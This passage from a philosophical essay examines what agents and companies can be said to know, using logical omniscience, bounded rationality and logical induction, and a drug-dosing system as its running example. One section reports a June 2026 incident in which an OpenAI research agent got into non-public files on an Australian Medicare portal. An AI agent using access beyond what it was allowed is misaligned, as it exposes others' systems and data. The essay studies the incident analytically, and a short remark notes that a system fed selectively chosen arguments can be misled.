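Diamantis proposes that a company knows what its employees know through their work, plus anything that can be closely inferred from that knowledge. How close an inference is depends on how much it would cost the company to gather and process the information, and on how many comparable companies have systems that would make the connection. The cost test suits the dosing case, because forwarding a bulletin costs little. The comparison with other companies is more doubtful. If no developer connected its instances, the danger of X would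 not count as obvious for any of them, yet the court in *The T. J. Hooper* refused to let an industry's neglect set the standard. His proposal is also meant to deter and punish corporate crime, so it may attribute knowledge to a company that its staff could not have used in time.

### OpenAI's Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles the dates from news reports and OpenAI's own account.

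| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access to the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, a government agency |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |

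The three accounts disagree about when OpenAI first had evidence of the access. The agent's context presumably contained a record of its actions on 18 June. If an agent counts as a member of the company, as an employee does, the sum account implies that OpenAI had the evidence that day. But other copies of the model would not have had this evidence unless they were given the record. On the sharing account, OpenAI had the evidence only from mid-August. On the procedures account, the date depends on when OpenAI's checks would have found the activity. The review that found it took place only after the Hugging Face incident in July, which suggests that routine checks would not have found the activity in June.

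OpenAI could not be expected to report the access before anyone there could have known about it, though it may have had good reason to monitor its agents more closely. Every account implies that OpenAI had the evidence from mid-August, so the scattering of evidence among its agents and staff can't explain the delay of about four weeks before the email. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says that it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

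The Australian government is a group too, and the email did not reach all of it at once. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says that the prime minister's office heard about the incident only on the weekend after 15 September. On the sum account, the government had evidence of the breach as soon as one employee at Services Australia read the email. But suppose an official at the Signals Directorate had to decide on 14 September which government systems to inspect first. The email would have been a strong reason to start with the Medicare portal, but another agency still had it, and the official would have had no reason to ask for it.

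## Whether an agent must be credited with everything its evidence implies

Diamantis wanted to avoid treating a company as knowing everything that follows from what its employees know. The standard theories of knowledge and probability treat every agent as knowing all the consequences of what it knows. An agent is logically omniscient if it is certain of every logical truth and believes everything that follows from what it believes. No person or AI system is logically omniscient, yet these theories seem to require it of anyone who is rational. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

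### Knowledge and probability

In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, the problem comes from how belief is defined. In a model that Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962, which Skipper and Bjerring discuss in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, an agent believes a claim if and only if the claim is true in every possible world (every complete way things could be) that might be the actual one as far as the agent can tell. If *B* follows from *A*, then *B* is true in every world where *A* is true, so an agent who believes *A* also believes *B*. The same reasoning applies to knowledge. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, notes the absurd consequence that anyone who knew the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the basic rules for whole numbers, would know all its theorems.

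In probability theory the problem comes from the axioms. Every logical truth has probability 1, no claim has a negative probability, and if two claims can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. If *B* follows from *A*, then *B* is true either because *A* is true or without *A* being true, so

P(*B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B* and not *A*) ≥ P(*A*).

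A person whose credences obey the probability axioms is never less confident of a consequence than of the claim it follows from. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, finds it implausible that rationality requires this. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, it was surely not irrational to be less confident of the theorem than of the axioms of arithmetic. Even the first proof Wiles presented contained an error.

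One objection to requiring logical omniscience is that there are infinitely many logical truths (mentioned in Titelbaum 2015, *Rationality's Fixed Point*). A defender can answer by limiting the requirement to claims the agent is considering. But this does not help when the agent is considering even one claim that matters to it and is hard to work out.

### How the evidence-relative ought inherits the problem

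Suppose the dosing system's context contains a table showing how the safe dose of X depends on a patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines. It also contains this patient's data. No line of either document warns against X, but a long calculation from the two shows that X is dangerous for this patient. Let *E* be the system's evidence and *D* the claim that X is dangerous. Since *D* follows from *E*, "*E* and *D*" is true exactly when *E* is, and

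P(*D* given *E*) = P(*E* and *D*) / P(*E*) = P(*E*) / P(*E*) = 1.

X is therefore worth −100, and the system ought to recommend Y, even if it couldn't do the calculation or would need a thousand years to do it. Doubts about the documents make little difference, because if the table and the data are 90% likely to be correct, the danger is at least 90% probable, far above the 3.6% at which Y becomes the better choice.

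Jill's inability to do a calculation can't change an evidential probability any more than her wishful thinking can.

Searching the drug database was worth 2.12 because the system's evidence left open what the search would find. But on these probabilities, the evidence already makes the danger certain, so calculating can't improve the expected value of the choice, and any delay counts against it. The system should therefore recommend Y immediately, without finding out why. Robert Stalnaker made the underlying point in 1991, arguing that computation makes no sense as an activity of an agent that already believes everything its beliefs imply.

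A variant of Jackson's case is a problem for the view the original was meant to support. Suppose a long calculation from Jill's notes would show which of drugs A and C cures John, but she can't finish it before she has to treat him. Given her evidence, one of those drugs then has probability 1 of curing him. Jill knows this, so she knows that B does not have the best prospects. A conscientious doctor would still give B. If that refutes the Objective View, it also refutes the Prospective View, as long as evidential probabilities assume logical omniscience. Only Zimmerman's later, narrower view avoids this problem, because Jill has not worked out the probabilities.

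### Omniscience as an ideal

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, accepts the requirement. Many people regard it as a convenient falsehood, like the assumption in some ecological models that the size of a population varies continuously, although animals come in whole numbers. Smithies thinks it is literally true of ideal rationality, so that any logical ignorance or error is a departure from the ideal. Ordinary standards, which allow for human limitations, are more relaxed. (The dosing calculation uses arithmetic as well as logic, but Smithies thinks the case for omniscience extends to other truths that one can establish by reasoning alone.)

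Smithies then has to explain why ideal rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about everything else. Richard Foley had objected that complete knowledge of the world is just as much an ideal. Imagining a demon, Smithies replies that a person it deceives about her surroundings can still be perfectly rational, but that if it makes contradictions seem true and she believes them, it has damaged her rationality. On his account, logical truths themselves justify belief in them, and an experience such as working through a proof only enables a person to use that justification.

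The demon's victim makes elementary mistakes, so the example does not show that missing the result of a thousand-step calculation is a failure of rationality. David Christensen tries to connect elementary mistakes with failures to see remote consequences. In his example, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but she is not confident that she is in danger. This is plainly irrational. According to Christensen, eliminating every mistake of this kind would eventually lead to logical omniscience, because a chain of simple steps leads from premises to even their most remote consequences.

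Dogramaci explains Kelly's mistake differently, using Gilbert Harman's proposal that people should not clutter their minds with useless conclusions, such as "either birds fly or the moon is made of cheese." On this view, a person must believe a simple or recognized consequence of what she knows only if she is, or ought to be, interested in it. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and the inference is simple. A remote theorem need not meet either condition.

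He also argues that no sense of "ideally rational" makes omniscience a genuine requirement. If the ideal is a simplification that ignores limits on memory and speed, it makes the theory easier to work with but gives no reason to believe the theory's absurd consequences. If an ideally rational person is instead someone who follows every norm of rationality perfectly, that person doesn't need unlimited speed, because "calculate faster" is not a norm of rationality.

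Christensen compares ideal rationality to ideal chess, which even Garry Kasparov can't play. Dogramaci replies that a chess player must move on every turn, whereas a thinker can often avoid forming an opinion. That reply is weaker when the thinker has to act, as with the dosing system, which must recommend something.

The comparison with chess is still a poor argument for letting the ideal guide action. Suppose a queen sacrifice would win in thirty moves, but the player can see only five moves ahead, and everything she can see suggests that she would lose her queen for nothing. She would be reckless to play the sacrifice, even though a computer could later show that it was the best move.

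Another objection is that evidence about one's own mistakes seems relevant even to a correct conclusion. Suppose the dosing system finishes the calculation correctly, then learns from a reliable log that a fifth of its calculations of this length are wrong. It seems the system should then become less certain of its answer. Smithies holds that such evidence can stop an agent from using its justification for a logical truth but can't take the justification away. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, objects that Smithies's view leads people to believe irrationally that they have been lucky, and concludes that even ideal rationality does not require omniscience.

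### Changing which worlds count as possible

Robbie Williams proposes a version of probability theory that replaces logically possible worlds with doxastically possible ones, the ways an agent thinks the world might be. The agent then has to be certain only of what is true in all of those worlds. Before doing the calculation, the dosing system thinks X might be safe, so it doesn't have to be certain that X is dangerous.

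Dogramaci objects that this theory no longer requires anything. Suppose someone gives rain a 50% chance, snow a 50% chance, and "rain or snow" a 75% chance. These numbers break the rules if the person thinks that rain and snow exclude each other. But the numbers are a reason to say that the person thinks it might both rain and snow. Any apparent mistake can be explained away like this. Even a student who understands a proof and is certain of its premises can doubt the conclusion without breaking any rule, if he thinks the conclusion might be false.

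Williams has suggested that an agent who accepts classical logic might be unable to treat violations of it as possible, whatever the agent says. But if such an agent was confident of the axioms, it would again have to be confident of Fermat's theorem. So the proposal either requires nothing of the agent or brings back the original problem.

Skipper and Bjerring show that if the worlds an agent considers possible must respect every obvious inference, they must also respect any difficult inference made up of obvious steps. Suppose *B* follows from *A* by a thousand obvious steps. If *A* is true in one of these worlds, the result of the first step is true there too, and therefore the result of the second, and so on until *B*.

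Stalnaker's own solution divides an agent's beliefs into fragments. Each fragment is logically perfect, but the agent may fail to combine one fragment's contents with another's. This fits Jill's two laboratory findings, which she has never compared, and it resembles the case of two instances that have read different documents. It fits the dosing calculation less well, because the calculation would still be long even if the table and the patient's data were in the same fragment.

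Stalnaker also asks what the idealization of omniscience is for. If the aim is to describe how much information a set of documents contains, ignoring the work of extracting it may be harmless. But deliberation consists largely of this work, so an account of deliberation has to include it.

### Requirements on reasoning

In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested that a person must be certain of a logical truth only if she knows that it is one. Dogramaci develops this into norms for reasoning, with two changes. The norms apply only to claims the agent is considering or ought to consider. They also depend on what she is in a position to know rather than on what she actually knows, because otherwise she could escape a requirement by refusing to believe something.

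One of Dogramaci's norms covers a person who is less confident of *q* than of *p* but is in a position to know that if *p* is true, so is *q*. She must raise her confidence in *q* or lower her confidence in *p* on the basis of that knowledge. If Jill is considering her two laboratory findings and a simple inference from them identifies the lethal drug, she must draw that inference. Dogramaci assumes that nobody is in a position to know a remote consequence without a proof, so the dosing system need not be certain of the danger before it has done the calculation.

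Yet the system ought to be interested in whether X is dangerous, and so perhaps in every intermediate result that leads to the answer. The first result follows from its evidence by a simple step, the second follows from the first by another, and so on. If the system had to draw each conclusion immediately, it would again have to know the answer at once. The best reply is that every step takes time, so by its deadline the system is required to have drawn only the conclusions it had time to draw. Dogramaci's norms do not specify how much time each step may take, so this would be an addition to them.

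The norms are also incomplete, because they allow the system almost any credence that X is dangerous until it is in a position to know this. At a credence of 0.01, X is worth 8.9, and at 0.5 it is worth −45. The norms do not favour either credence, so they can't determine which drug the system ought to recommend. Dogramaci acknowledges that it is hard to state conditions that a credence must meet to be rational.

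### Counting steps

Skipper and Bjerring keep the laws of probability but apply them to what an agent can infer with limited resources. Let *n* be the number of inference steps the agent can perform. *A* *n*-entails *B* if the agent's inference rules lead from *A* to *B* in at most *n* steps. Skipper and Bjerring prove the following:

If *A* *n*-entails *B*, and the agent's credence in *A* is *x*, then some reasoning of at most *n* steps would give the agent a credence of at least *x* in *B*.

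Suppose the dosing calculation takes 40 steps, and the system's credence that the table and the data are both correct is 0.9. If the system can perform 50 steps, it can reach a credence of at least 0.9 that X is dangerous. If it can perform only 30, and no shorter calculation exists, the theorem does not guarantee that it can reach that credence. The requirement does not lead to omniscience, because two inferences that the agent can each perform separately may be too long when combined.

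A system that can perform 40 steps may still be unable to find the right ones. If three inferences were possible at each step, there would be 3⁴⁰, or about 12 billion billion, sequences. This hardly matters for a routine calculation, where the system knows what to do next, but it matters a great deal for a proof that nobody has found.

Franz Berto and Mark Jago raise a different worry, that the theory describes what an agent can infer but not what it should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if "ought" implies "can", the theory at least rules out some demands. They do not think a formal theory should prescribe which inferences to make, any more than which evidence to collect.

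One could fill the gap by treating calculation like collecting evidence. Kiesewetter's general constraint, which concerns the evidence an agent would have if it did as it ought, would then also cover the conclusions the agent would have drawn. If the system has time for the calculation and ought to do it, it ought to recommend Y at the end, even though it doesn't know this at the beginning. If it has no time, the unfinished calculation has no more bearing on what it ought to do than the warning in an unsearched database.

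### The case for bounded rationality

Applying this extension requires knowing when an agent ought to calculate. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, defends an approach that starts from this sort of question. Nobody has to lift a five-ton boulder, and walking from Oxford to London may be irrational even for someone who could do it. Similarly, a person can't have a duty to do reasoning that is beyond her, and reasoning within her abilities may take more effort than it is worth. Thorstad therefore assesses how people inquire as well as the beliefs they end up with.

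On this approach, it is often rational to use a heuristic, which typically uses only part of the evidence or draws only some of the inferences the evidence supports. In Thorstad's example, someone has to identify a distant tree, and her evidence makes it 70% likely to be a pine and 30% likely to be a birch. She could survey everything she knows and answer "pine", which would be right 70% of the time. Or she could answer from a single sample of her memory, which would point to a pine 70% of the time and a birch 30% of the time. She would then be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Taking the majority of three samples would raise this only to about 61%. When time is short, the single sample may be the rational choice, even though it sometimes leads her to the less probable answer.

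Jennifer Carr objects that there is no principled way to decide which limitations matter. Slow processing, unlike overconfidence, seems to lower the standard a thinker has to meet. Thorstad proposes holding fixed the agent's cognitive architecture, the features that stay constant over time and across tasks. A person's architecture includes the capacity of her working memory but not its current contents.

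This proposal is harder to apply to a language model. Its context length and speed are clearly architectural. But its parameters also stay constant while it is in use, so a habit of ignoring patients' body weight that it acquired in training might count as architecture too. The habit shouldn't count if the same model could follow a more careful procedure, such as going through the patient's data line by line.

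### Guiding a choice and assessing it

Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, argues that ideal and ordinary standards rank beliefs in the same way but hold different circumstances fixed. She draws an analogy with returning library books. Kerry ought to return her books by six o'clock, but given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements can be true. Similarly, the dosing system's evidence might require one recommendation if we ignore the system's limits and another if we take them into account.

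The principle that "ought" implies "can" does not settle which circumstances to hold fixed when judging what an agent can do. The dosing system can recommend Y at any moment, just as someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can still turn the dial to the right numbers. But it can't work out before the deadline that its evidence favours Y. An "ought" that guides action has to hold this inability fixed as well.

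The table applies each approach to the choice between X and Y, although most are theories of belief. It assumes that X is dangerous and that the calculation would show this.

| Approach | There is time to calculate | There is no time to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Logical omniscience | Recommend Y at once | Recommend Y |
| Doxastically possible worlds | Follow whatever credences the system has | Follow whatever credences the system has |
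| Norms on reasoning | Recommend Y after drawing the required inferences | No verdict |
| Counting steps | The system can become confident of the danger, and should then recommend Y | No verdict |
| Bounded rationality | Calculate if the result is worth the delay, then recommend Y | Follow the best method the system has time for |

Logical omniscience is a useful standard for assessing a choice afterwards. Suppose the system runs out of time, recommends X and harms the patient. A developer who finishes the calculation can see that the documents already implied the danger. The remedy is then more computing time or a better calculator, whereas a missing table would call for better documents. This does not show that the system should have recommended Y with the resources it had.

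Bounded rationality comes closest to guiding the choice, but it needs a way to estimate a calculation's worth before anyone has done it. If the calculation had a 2% chance of revealing a danger, it would be worth 2.12, the same as the database search. The axioms do not allow this estimate, because they assign probability 1 from the start to any danger that follows from the evidence. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who has written about Stalnaker's problem, wants a model that does not treat all information as instantly accessible, preferably without assumptions about the agent's cognitive architecture, but he is not sure that this is possible. *The problem of logical omniscience* (Estrup, 2025) develops a framework for the computational resources that an agent's inferences require. Whether a calculation is worthwhile also depends on how likely it is to change the recommendation. Logical induction,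 a method for assigning probabilities to claims that an agent has not yet proved or refuted, is an attempt to supply that probability.

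## Probabilities for claims the agent has not yet worked out

Suppose a computer picks a whole number at random from those near 10¹⁰⁰ and shows an agent all its digits. A ticket that costs 1 will pay 100 if the number is prime. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) explains that a random number near *x* has about a 1 in ln *x* chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Here ln *x* is about 230, so the chance is about 0.43% and the ticket is a bad buy.

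The agent then notices that the last digit is odd. This rules out half of the possible numbers but none of the primes, so the probability that the number is prime doubles. Finding that 3 does not divide the number multiplies the probability by 3/2, and finding the same for 5 multiplies it by 5/4.

| What the agent has worked out | Probability that the number is prime | Expected value of the ticket |
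|---|---|---|
| Only the number's size | 0.43% | −0.57 |
| It is odd | 0.87% | −0.13 |
| 3 does not divide it either | 1.30% | 0.30 |
| 5 does not divide it either | 1.63% | 0.63 |
| The result of a primality test | Almost 0% or almost 100% | About −1 or about 99 |

The agent has observed nothing new since it saw the digits, but a bad bet has become a good one because the agent has done some reasoning. Under the usual axioms, the probability that the number is prime was always 0 or 1, because the digits determine the answer. The figures in the table are still a sound guide to betting. An agent that bought a ticket for every such number would lose 0.57 per ticket on average, while one that bought tickets only for numbers it had found were not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 would gain 0.63.

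The dosing system needs such a probability to decide whether its long calculation is worth starting. Researchers have proposed several theories of these probabilities.

### Hacking and the possibilities still open

A standard argument for the probability axioms uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that a person's own credences recommend but that together lose money in every possible state of the world. Credences are coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.43% that a number is prime and buys a ticket for 0.4 that pays out only if it is. If the number is not prime, the agent loses money in every possible state, so its credence is incoherent. A bookmaker only has to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't to make a Dutch book against it.

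Under Ian Hacking's 1967 proposal, which led to Dogramaci's norms on reasoning, bets are objectionable only if they lose in every state that the agent has not yet ruled out. A credence of 0.43% that the number is prime is therefore coherent until the agent finds a factor, after which any credence above 0 is incoherent.

Like those norms, the proposal does not determine which credence the agent should have before it has a proof, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016). A credence of 50% would also have been coherent at the start, and at 50% the ticket seems worth 49.

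### Garber and the problem of old evidence

Daniel Garber came to the same subject through a puzzle about science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Clark Glymour objected that Bayesian theories can't allow this. If *e* is the old evidence and *T* the new theory, *e* is already certain, so P(*e*) and P(*e* given *T*) are both 1, and

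P(*T* given *e*) = P(*T*) × P(*e* given *T*) / P(*e*) = P(*T*).

Old evidence could therefore never support a new theory. Garber argues in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that Einstein became more confident in his theory because he discovered that it implied the evidence. A logically omniscient scientist could not make that discovery, because he would have known the implication as soon as he thought of the theory.

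One way to represent the discovery is to require only that the scientist set P(*e* given *T*) to 1 and then restore coherence. Garber rejects this approach, which generally allows confidence in the theory to rise, fall or stay the same. In Einstein's case it changes nothing, because P(*e* given *T*) was already 1.

He instead treats "*T* implies *e*" as a claim that the scientist can learn like any other. His method gives up the idea of a single language for all of science and uses a small language built for the problem at hand. In that language "*A* implies *B*" is a simple sentence with no internal structure, so coherence does not force its probability to be 0 or 1. To make the sentence behave like an implication, Garber adds one condition:

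P(*A* and *B* and "*A* implies *B*") = P(*A* and "*A* implies *B*").

This means that the agent leaves no room for *A* and "*A* implies *B*" to be true while *B* is false. Garber proves that some probability functions meet the condition and still give nearly every sentence of this form a value strictly between 0 and 1. (The exception is an implication from a tautology to a contradiction.)

Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in a new theory. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it implies Mercury's known motion if it is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. When she finds that it does, her credence should rise to

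(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6.

Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach of this type can solve Glymour's problem, and that the classical theory already has a straightforward solution. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that later versions, which allow a theory to explain the evidence without strictly implying it, are unsound or under-motivated. These objections concern how evidence supports theories, so they do not affect Garber's proof that a coherent agent can be uncertain about an implication.

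In the dosing case, that proof means the system can coherently have a credence of 0.02 that its documents imply that X is dangerous. If it has no other reason to suspect danger, X is worth 7.8 and doing the calculation first is worth 2.12 more, as common sense suggests. But a credence of 0.5 would be just as coherent, so Garber's theory allows the right figure but doesn't select it. The theory also still requires certainty about every tautology of the small language. Checking one that contains fifty simple sentences can mean going through 2⁵⁰ (over a million billion) combinations of true and false.

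### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues add a test that arbitrary probabilities eventually fail. They imagine a slow process that proves theorems and adds them to a list each day. A reasoner publishes a probability for every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities daily.

The probabilities serve as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) a probability of 98%, anyone can buy or sell a share in it for 98 cents.

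A trader is a program that reads the history of prices and issues orders to buy and sell. It has to be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to produce its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

Many of a trader's shares are in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted, so its holdings have no single value. Garrabrant and colleagues value them under every assignment of true and false that is logically consistent with the theorems listed so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these valuations, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and it gains 50 cents every day from then on.

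The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many results from this criterion, usually by describing a trader that would profit if the result were false. If the price of a sentence kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time. So every price must converge to a limit. These limits obey the probability axioms, and theorems have a limiting probability of 1.

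A program that waited for proofs could also give theorems probability 1 eventually, but a logical inductor can give them high probability before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes far longer to run on each new input. The sentence "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down but may be very slow to verify. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability a logical inductor gives the *n*th such sentence on day *n* approaches 1, however long verification would take. They compare this to the mathematician G.H. Hardy, who could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of his others.

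When no efficient program can find a pattern, the prices approach the overall frequency. For example, if the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit of π is 7" approaches 10 cents. A logical inductor's current probabilities also come to match its expected later probabilities, just as the probability before reading a report equals the average expected afterwards.

The algorithm that meets the criterion has three parts. The first alters each trader so that it can't lose more than a set budget. The second combines the altered traders into a single trader, which would exploit the market if any efficient trader could. The third computes how the combined trader would respond to possible prices and picks prices at which its orders gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

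Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each order to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the sentences at once.

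### What the criterion permits today

In the primality example, logical induction could keep a probability such as 0.43% or 1.63% only if its traders were too slow to run a primality test. Suppose that on day *n* the market has to price the claim that a certain *n*-digit number is prime. The time a primality test needs grows only polynomially with the number of digits, so an efficient trader could run the test and trade on the result. The prices must therefore approach 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues allow for slower traders, which would make the reasoner less capable but quicker. The right probability then depends on what limit someone chooses for the traders' computation.

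The criterion concerns an endless series of days, which is a bigger problem for decisions. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary ones, the result would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from a limited number of mistakes. The criterion therefore allows the dosing system to assign any probability to danger today.

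Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", since it wastes computation, may take extremely long to reach good probabilities, and does not select what to reason about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. The dosing system needs such an estimate to determine whether its calculation would finish in time.

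### Bounded inductive rationality

A theory can also be used to evaluate an agent's choices directly. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces one decision after another. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given.

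The agent also has a set of hypotheses to consider, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational, in the sense that Oesterheld and colleagues define, if it meets two conditions:

- *No overestimation:* in the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- *Coverage:* if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

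We can apply this to the dosing case by rescaling the outcomes so that harm from X counts as 0, Y as about 0.964 and a safe dose of X as 1. Suppose the system treats an endless series of patients, X is dangerous for 5% of them, and the system has neither the time to do the calculation for any patient nor a quicker way to tell who is at risk. A hypothesis that always recommends X and predicts 0.98 earns only 0.95 on average, so its shortfall grows by an average of 0.03 per test and the system can reject it. A hypothesis that recommends Y and predicts 0.964 is always accurate. The system must therefore come to estimate at least 0.964, and because it can't overestimate, it must earn at least that much on average. It can do so only by recommending Y to nearly everyone. If X were dangerous for only 2% of patients, the same reasoning would lead the system to recommend X.

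The theory also handles decisions in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. For example, an agent might choose between a guaranteed reward of 1/2 and an option that gives 1 if the agent's program takes the 1/2 and 0 if it doesn't. A logically omniscient agent knows what its program will choose. If it knows it will take the 1/2, the other option is worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it knows it will take the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should take the 1/2. An agent that meets the two conditions avoids this contradiction and learns to take the guaranteed 1/2.

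However, the theory has a serious drawback as a guide to one patient's treatment, because it requires the system to keep giving X to some patients for whom Y has the higher expected value. Some hypothesis will always recommend X with an estimated reward of 1, and the system has to test it repeatedly because that estimate is higher than any realistic one. These tests can become so rare that they hardly affect the average reward, but each one still exposes a patient to an unjustified risk.

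The theory also doesn't specify what an agent should do at the start. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss a choice between a guaranteed 0.6 and a bet that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. If nobody can predict the digit, the bet seems to be worth 0.5, and a rational agent must learn to value bets like this accordingly, though not necessarily on the first occasion. Oesterheld and colleagues go further and deny that people could, in practice, use any theory to determine the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture.

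### Estimates that change with arguments

Mathematicians make reasonable guesses about individual claims, often without a long series of similar cases to learn from. Christiano and colleagues trace many of these guesses to what they call the presumption of independence. Someone who knows the probabilities of two claims, but nothing about how the claims are related, treats them as independent and multiplies the probabilities to estimate how likely it is that both are true.

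The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If the chance that a number up to *N* is prime is about 1/ln *N*, the presumption of independence gives a chance of about 1/(ln *N*)² that *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime. This implies that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved. The estimate needs correcting, mainly because *x* + 2 is always odd when *x* is. All the known corrections together raise it by about 30%.

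The same reasoning fails for *x* and *x* + 1. It again predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities measure uncertainty due to chance, but not the possibility that somebody will notice a connection everyone has missed.

They want to turn this kind of reasoning into a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a claim and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. Suppose X is dangerous only if two long calculations both give high results, and each result is high for 20% of patients. Without further arguments, an estimator would multiply these chances and return 4%. X is then worth 5.6, so the system ought to recommend Y. Someone then points out that weak kidneys raise one result and lower the other, so both are high for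 only 1% of patients. This raises X's value to 8.9, so the system ought to recommend X instead.

A logical inductor would respond this way to the argument about twin primes only after learning from experience that arguments of that type lead to good predictions. An estimator should respond as soon as it receives the argument, which is what an agent with one decision to make needs.

Nobody has a satisfactory estimator. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that an estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, its estimates should agree with any proof it is given, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They know of no estimator with all six. Later work has refined the list. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies similar conditions, and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024)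 proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

Even a perfect estimator would sometimes become less accurate as it received more arguments. Suppose three unknown numbers are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the best estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that one of them is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the sum is −1, and the valid proof has increased the estimate's error from 1 to 2.

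Chance errors like this are tolerable, but Christiano and colleagues warn that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some. A company selling X could give the dosing system only those valid arguments that make X look safe. The system would need to consider who chose the arguments, just as it must consider who wrote a web page.

### Finding a figure for one decision

None of these theories yet gives an evidential probability that could determine what an agent ought to do in a single case. Hacking's and Garber's theories permit too many probabilities, and the standards for logical inductors and Oesterheld's agents apply only in the long run. A heuristic estimator would give the right sort of probability, based on the evidence and the reasoning done so far, but it remains a goal.

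An agent can still have a well-supported probability if it knows how similar calculations have turned out. The 0.43% for primes is well supported because mathematicians know how common primes are near 10¹⁰⁰. Similarly, the dosing system may have finished its long calculation for 1,000 earlier patients and found a danger for 20 of them. If it knows nothing that distinguishes the new patient from those patients, its evidence supports a probability of danger of about 2%. It should do the calculation if it has time and the loss from the delay is less than 2.12. Otherwise, it should recommend X.

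But the system usually has more information than that. Suppose 50 of the earlier patients had kidneys as weak as the new patient's, and the calculation found a danger for 4 of them. That suggests a probability of 8%. X is then worth only 1.2, so the system should recommend Y if it has no time to calculate. The smaller group resembles the patient more closely, but 50 patients are too few to give a precise rate. A sensible figure probably lies between 2% and 8%, and the system's choice depends on whether that figure is above 3.6%.

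## When a computation is feasible for the agent

The dosing system should do its long calculation if it is able to finish in time and the result is likely to be worth the delay. But "able" could mean several things. There are at least four possible definitions of the conclusions we may credit an agent with:

- *Actual computation:* the agent has already worked out the conclusion.
- *Possible computation:* before it has to act, the agent could run some program that outputs the conclusion.
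- *Known method:* before it has to act, the agent could reach the conclusion by a method it knows.
- *Efficient algorithm:* some efficient algorithm gives the conclusion, whether or not anyone knows the algorithm.

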